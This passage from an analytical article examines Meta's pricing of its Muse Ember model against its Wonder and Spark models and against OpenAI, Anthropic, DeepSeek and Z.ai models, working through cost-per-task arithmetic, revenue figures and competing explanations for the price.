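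On the same call, Zuckerberg argued that because training is a large fixed cost, a company that has paid it should sell as much high-margin use of its models as it can. The source for this is *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), a shortened Chinese translation on the financial site 东方财富网 (Eastmoney). Zuckerberg was talking about Muse Wonder and its successors, 19 days before Ember came out, so the remark does not establish that Ember has a high margin.

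Meta's sales to developers were still tiny at that point. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue in the third quarter. Outside advertising and hardware, Meta took in $1.1 billion, mainly from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions. If that $1.1 billion includes model access, Meta earned at most about half a billion dollars from model access. Ember alone will not change this soon. To bring in 1% of Meta's quarterly revenue from Ember, Meta would have to sell 3.4 billion of the 19-cent coding sessions priced earlier each quarter, or about 37 million a day.

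Meta expects to earn more from consumers than from developers. Its personal agent, also called Muse, shops, manages calendars and does other errands. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. Zuckerberg expects the agent to earn more per user than Meta's apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). The apps already earn hundreds of dollars a year per American user. A developer would have to run more than a thousand coding sessions on Ember to spend that much.

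Zuckerberg described the same priority in Cheeky Pint's October interview, *Muse Wonder*. He recalled deciding to spend $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the models. He said Meta trains its own models because they will help it run the company and because its products need a particular mix of skills, such as understanding images and video. He was explaining the whole programme, not Ember, but his reasons mean that Meta would train models even if no outside developer bought any.

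### Planning with Wonder and executing with Ember

Meta released Wonder on 12 October to run "personal and professional agents" (headline of Riley 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*). Deutscher reports that Meta optimised Ember for the smaller tasks that a large model like Wonder delegates.

Artificial Analysis found that Wonder at max effort scores 44 on the Intelligence Index at $6.95 per task, compared with 36 at $0.14 for Ember. The extra eight points therefore cost $6.81 per task. Nearly all of that difference comes from the price per token. Wonder costs forty times as much as Ember for fresh input and output, and *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* lists its cached input at $0.20 per million tokens, fifty times Ember's price. Wonder's measured cost per task is about 51 times Ember's, so the two models must use similar numbers of tokens.

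The earlier example of forty supplier contracts shows what a developer saves by dividing a job. Suppose each contract, with its instructions, is 15,000 tokens long and the model writes 1,000 tokens about it, including reasoning. In its first request, the planning model reads 10,000 tokens and writes a 2,000-token brief. In its second, it rereads those 12,000 tokens along with 8,000 tokens of findings and writes a 3,000-token report.

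| | Wonder does everything | Wonder plans, Ember reads | Ember does everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and final report | $0.18 | $0.18 | less than $0.01 |
| Reading forty contracts | $3.20 | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Total | $3.38 | $0.26 | $0.08 |

Dividing the job cuts its cost by 92%, which leaves money to correct mistakes. Having Wonder reread one contract costs 8 cents, the same as having Ember read all forty. If Wonder had to redo ten of them, the job would still cost only $1.06, but identifying which ten to redo is a harder problem than the cost.

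In the divided job, about 70% of the money goes to Wonder, so the planning work is worth more than twice as much to Meta as the reading. Replacing Ember with GLM-5.3-Flash at Z.ai's prices would raise the total by only 3 cents, so the choice between cheap subagents hardly affects the bill once a large model does the planning.

### The rest of the Muse range

Ember is cheap even compared with Meta's other models.

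| Model | Fresh input | Output | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | $4.00 | $20.00 | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Spark Open | – | – | 39 | $0.84 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.25 | $4.25 | 37 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Contributor | $0.10 | $0.20 | 37 | – |
| Muse Ember | $0.10 | $0.50 | 36 | $0.14 |

TrustList took the score for Spark 1.3 from Meta's own page. If the score is right, Spark scores one point higher than Ember but, at its standard rate, costs more than twelve times as much for input and eight and a half times as much for output. Spark may still be better at particular jobs, but Ember must have removed much of the reason to buy it at full price.

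In exchange for training data, Meta charges Spark's Contributor customers 92% less than the standard price for fresh input and 95% less for output. Either the standard price includes a very large margin, or Meta loses money on Contributor customers and treats their data as part of the payment. The low limit on Contributor requests fits the second explanation better, since Meta would have less reason to limit requests if it profited from each one.

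On launch day, Artificial Analysis named only Meta's own API and Muse Code as sales channels for Ember, while TrustList lists Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud, citing Meta's page. Oracle was one of Meta's five launch partners, so at least the Oracle listing is plausible. Selling through large cloud companies also fits what Zuckerberg said in July, that Meta was expanding distribution through partners and more coding agents. Many companies already have contracts and security approval with Google or Oracle, and can add a model there without negotiating with Meta.

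Muse Spark Open, Meta's main open-weight model, came out on 15 October with 816 billion parameters. Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model. In *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*, Aleinikov (2026) points out that "American" is an important qualifier, since two Chinese models, Z.ai's full-size GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, score 45 and 44. But both cost about $2 per task, more than twice as much as Spark Open, which writes about half as many tokens as GLM 5.3.

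Spark Open's licence is also stricter than the MIT licence on the two Chinese Flash models. Every product that uses Spark Open must display a notice naming the model, and a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million. Large hosts have started a price war over GLM-5.3-Flash, but they would need Meta's consent to do the same with Spark Open.

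### Did Meta match its American rivals?

There is strong evidence that Meta set Ember's price to match its competitors' prices. Meta was the third company in seven weeks to choose $0.10 and $0.50, after OpenAI and Anthropic. Three companies with different models and data centres are unlikely to have arrived at the same two prices from their own costs. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only competitors in Meta's launch charts. When headline prices are equal, buyers compare scores and token use, and Ember does well against both competitors on these measures.

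Matching explains only part of Meta's pricing. Meta set the cached rate 60% below the other two, and Ember scores eight points higher than Luna, so Meta could probably have charged a little more than OpenAI and still found customers. It did not, which suggests that it wanted customers more than margin, as one would expect of a company that entered this market late.

If this explanation is right, Meta would have little reason to cut its price first, but it should respond within weeks when OpenAI or Anthropic next cuts the price of a small model.

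### Was the price an answer to the Chinese models?

The cached rate is the best evidence that Meta priced Ember to compete with DeepSeek, because it is much closer to DeepSeek's off-peak rate than to Haiku's or Luna's. An agent developer who chose DeepSeek for its cheap cache has less reason to stay, since Ember's fresh input and output cost less.

But low cached rates also help Ember compete with Haiku and Luna, so they fit either aim. Meta's other choices suggest that it isn't targeting the Chinese models. Artificial Analysis, not Meta, published the comparison in which Ember costs about a quarter as much per task as either Chinese model. If Meta were trying to win over those models' users, it would probably have put that result in its own charts. Meta also triples Ember's rates above 200,000 tokens, where DeepSeek is cheapest.

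The larger objection is that Ember is proprietary, so it lacks the advantages of open weights, and some hosts already charge far less for GLM than Ember costs for extraction. Spark Open is a more direct answer to Chinese open weights, but it is far too large for the same low-cost work. Meta's small open model, Muse Glimmer, has 30 billion parameters, but in October *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* listed it at $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output, well above Ember and both Chinese models.

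If Meta mainly wanted to win customers from DeepSeek and Z.ai, the obvious next step would be to publish the weights of Ember or a similar model under a licence that lets hosts compete. Dropping the higher rates for long requests would be a weaker sign of that aim.

### Is Ember meant to bring developers to Meta's larger models?

This explanation of why Meta wants the business fits its executives' statements better than any other. Li wants recurring revenue from companies, and Zuckerberg wants to spread the cost of training over more customers. In the contract job above, a developer spends about $2.30 on Wonder for every dollar spent on Ember. Meta already does something similar with hardware. On the October call, Zuckerberg said Meta does not price its devices to make large profits on them, because it wants to build a software business on top of them.

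Muse Code gives Meta another way to keep customers. Ember's best coding results come from that tool, and a programmer who installs it to use the cheap model can easily switch to the expensive one.

Wonder is the weak point, because OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 on the same index at $1.27 per task, 11 points more than Wonder for less than a fifth of the cost. Nothing in Ember's price prevents a developer from planning with Sol and handing the small steps to Ember, which would leave Meta with only the smaller part of the bill. Cline's founder recommended Ember as a subagent for teams that use their own agent programs, which may well use another company's model as the main model. Wonder may be better at the personal tasks Meta trained it for than its index score indicates, but those tasks matter less to a company choosing a model to plan coding work.

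Meta would therefore need a better or much cheaper planning model for this to work. On the October call, Zuckerberg said that a larger model was in development and that Meta would soon release lighter ones with Wonder's level of intelligence. Ember matches Wonder on office automation but trails it by eight points overall, so he was probably referring to at least one model besides Ember. A discount for using Ember and Wonder together would be even clearer evidence of this aim.

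### Does the price simply pass on low costs?

Ember is probably cheap to run. Meta calls it its smallest and most efficient model. If that comparison includes Glimmer, Ember has fewer than 30 billion parameters, less than a tenth of GLM-5.3-Flash's 320 billion. It would then need far less memory than GLM, but not necessarily less computation per token, since GLM uses only 18 billion parameters for each token. But Meta may have meant only its proprietary models, in which case Ember could be larger than Glimmer.

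Meta also needs efficient models for itself. Zuckerberg said that Muse, the personal agent, uses a lot of computing capacity and that he expected to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year. He said part of that work was distillation, which transfers the abilities of the largest models to smaller ones. Deutscher reports that Ember is the first model Meta trained with Wonder's help, although Meta did not specify which part of the training Wonder did. Meta also has reason to want a cheap model of its own because payments to other companies for AI tokens contributed to its rising expenses in both the second and third quarters.

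If Meta needs such a model anyway, selling it to outsiders costs only the extra computing. That makes a low price possible but doesn't explain these exact prices. A price based on Meta's costs probably wouldn't match Haiku's and Luna's to the cent. The cached rate is the most likely to reflect costs, because it differs from theirs and because the amount of storage needed for repeated text depends heavily on a model's design.

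Prices over the next year should help settle this. If Meta gets close to the efficiency it has promised and passes on the savings, the price of Ember or its successor should fall sharply even if competitors don't cut theirs. If Ember stays at $0.10 and $0.50 while Meta's costs fall, competition is setting the price.

### Whether Ember sells above or below cost

The answer depends partly on what counts as a cost:

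profit = tokens sold × (price per token − running cost per token) − cost of training

A company can make money on every request and still lose money on the model. If training had cost $50 million, for example, and Meta kept 5 cents from each 19-cent coding session, it would need a billion sessions to break even. But if Meta would have trained Ember for its own products anyway, the training cost has little bearing on whether outside sales are worthwhile.

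The best public evidence on running costs is what the hosts of open models charge. Some of them charge less for GLM-5.3-Flash than Meta does for Ember, on both the extraction calls and the coding session. If these hosts come close to covering their costs, and Ember needs no more computing than GLM, then Meta earns something on each request. The hosts may, however, be selling idle capacity at a loss.

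If other companies will pay well above Meta's own cost to rent its chips, as the offers Zuckerberg mentioned in July suggest, Meta gives up that rent for every hour the chips serve Ember. Ember could cover its electricity and hardware costs and still earn less than Meta would get by leasing out the same chips. A company short of computing capacity might accept that for a while to win customers, but it would be odd to do so for long.

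Meta could afford to lose money on Ember. It made a profit of $9.86 billion in the third quarter, even after a charge of almost the same size for a legal settlement. Its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was still about −$2.1 billion because it spent $34.9 billion on data centres and other equipment. Meta can therefore pay for a price war out of its advertising income, but these figures are not evidence that it is fighting one with Ember. It earns so little from developers that even a large percentage loss on Ember would not show in its accounts.

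### After the release

DeepSeek and Z.ai had not lowered their list prices by 30 November, three weeks after Ember came out. DeepSeek's off-peak rates were the same as in September, and Z.ai had ended its launch discount. Neither company seems to have treated Ember as an urgent threat, though three weeks is a short time and many people who use their models buy access from other hosts.

Adoption is harder to judge from outside Meta. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter publish how many tokens their own customers use, but this excludes what developers buy directly from Meta or use in Muse Code. Meta released Wonder and Ember after its third quarter ended, so its results for October to December will be the first to include any sales of the two models.
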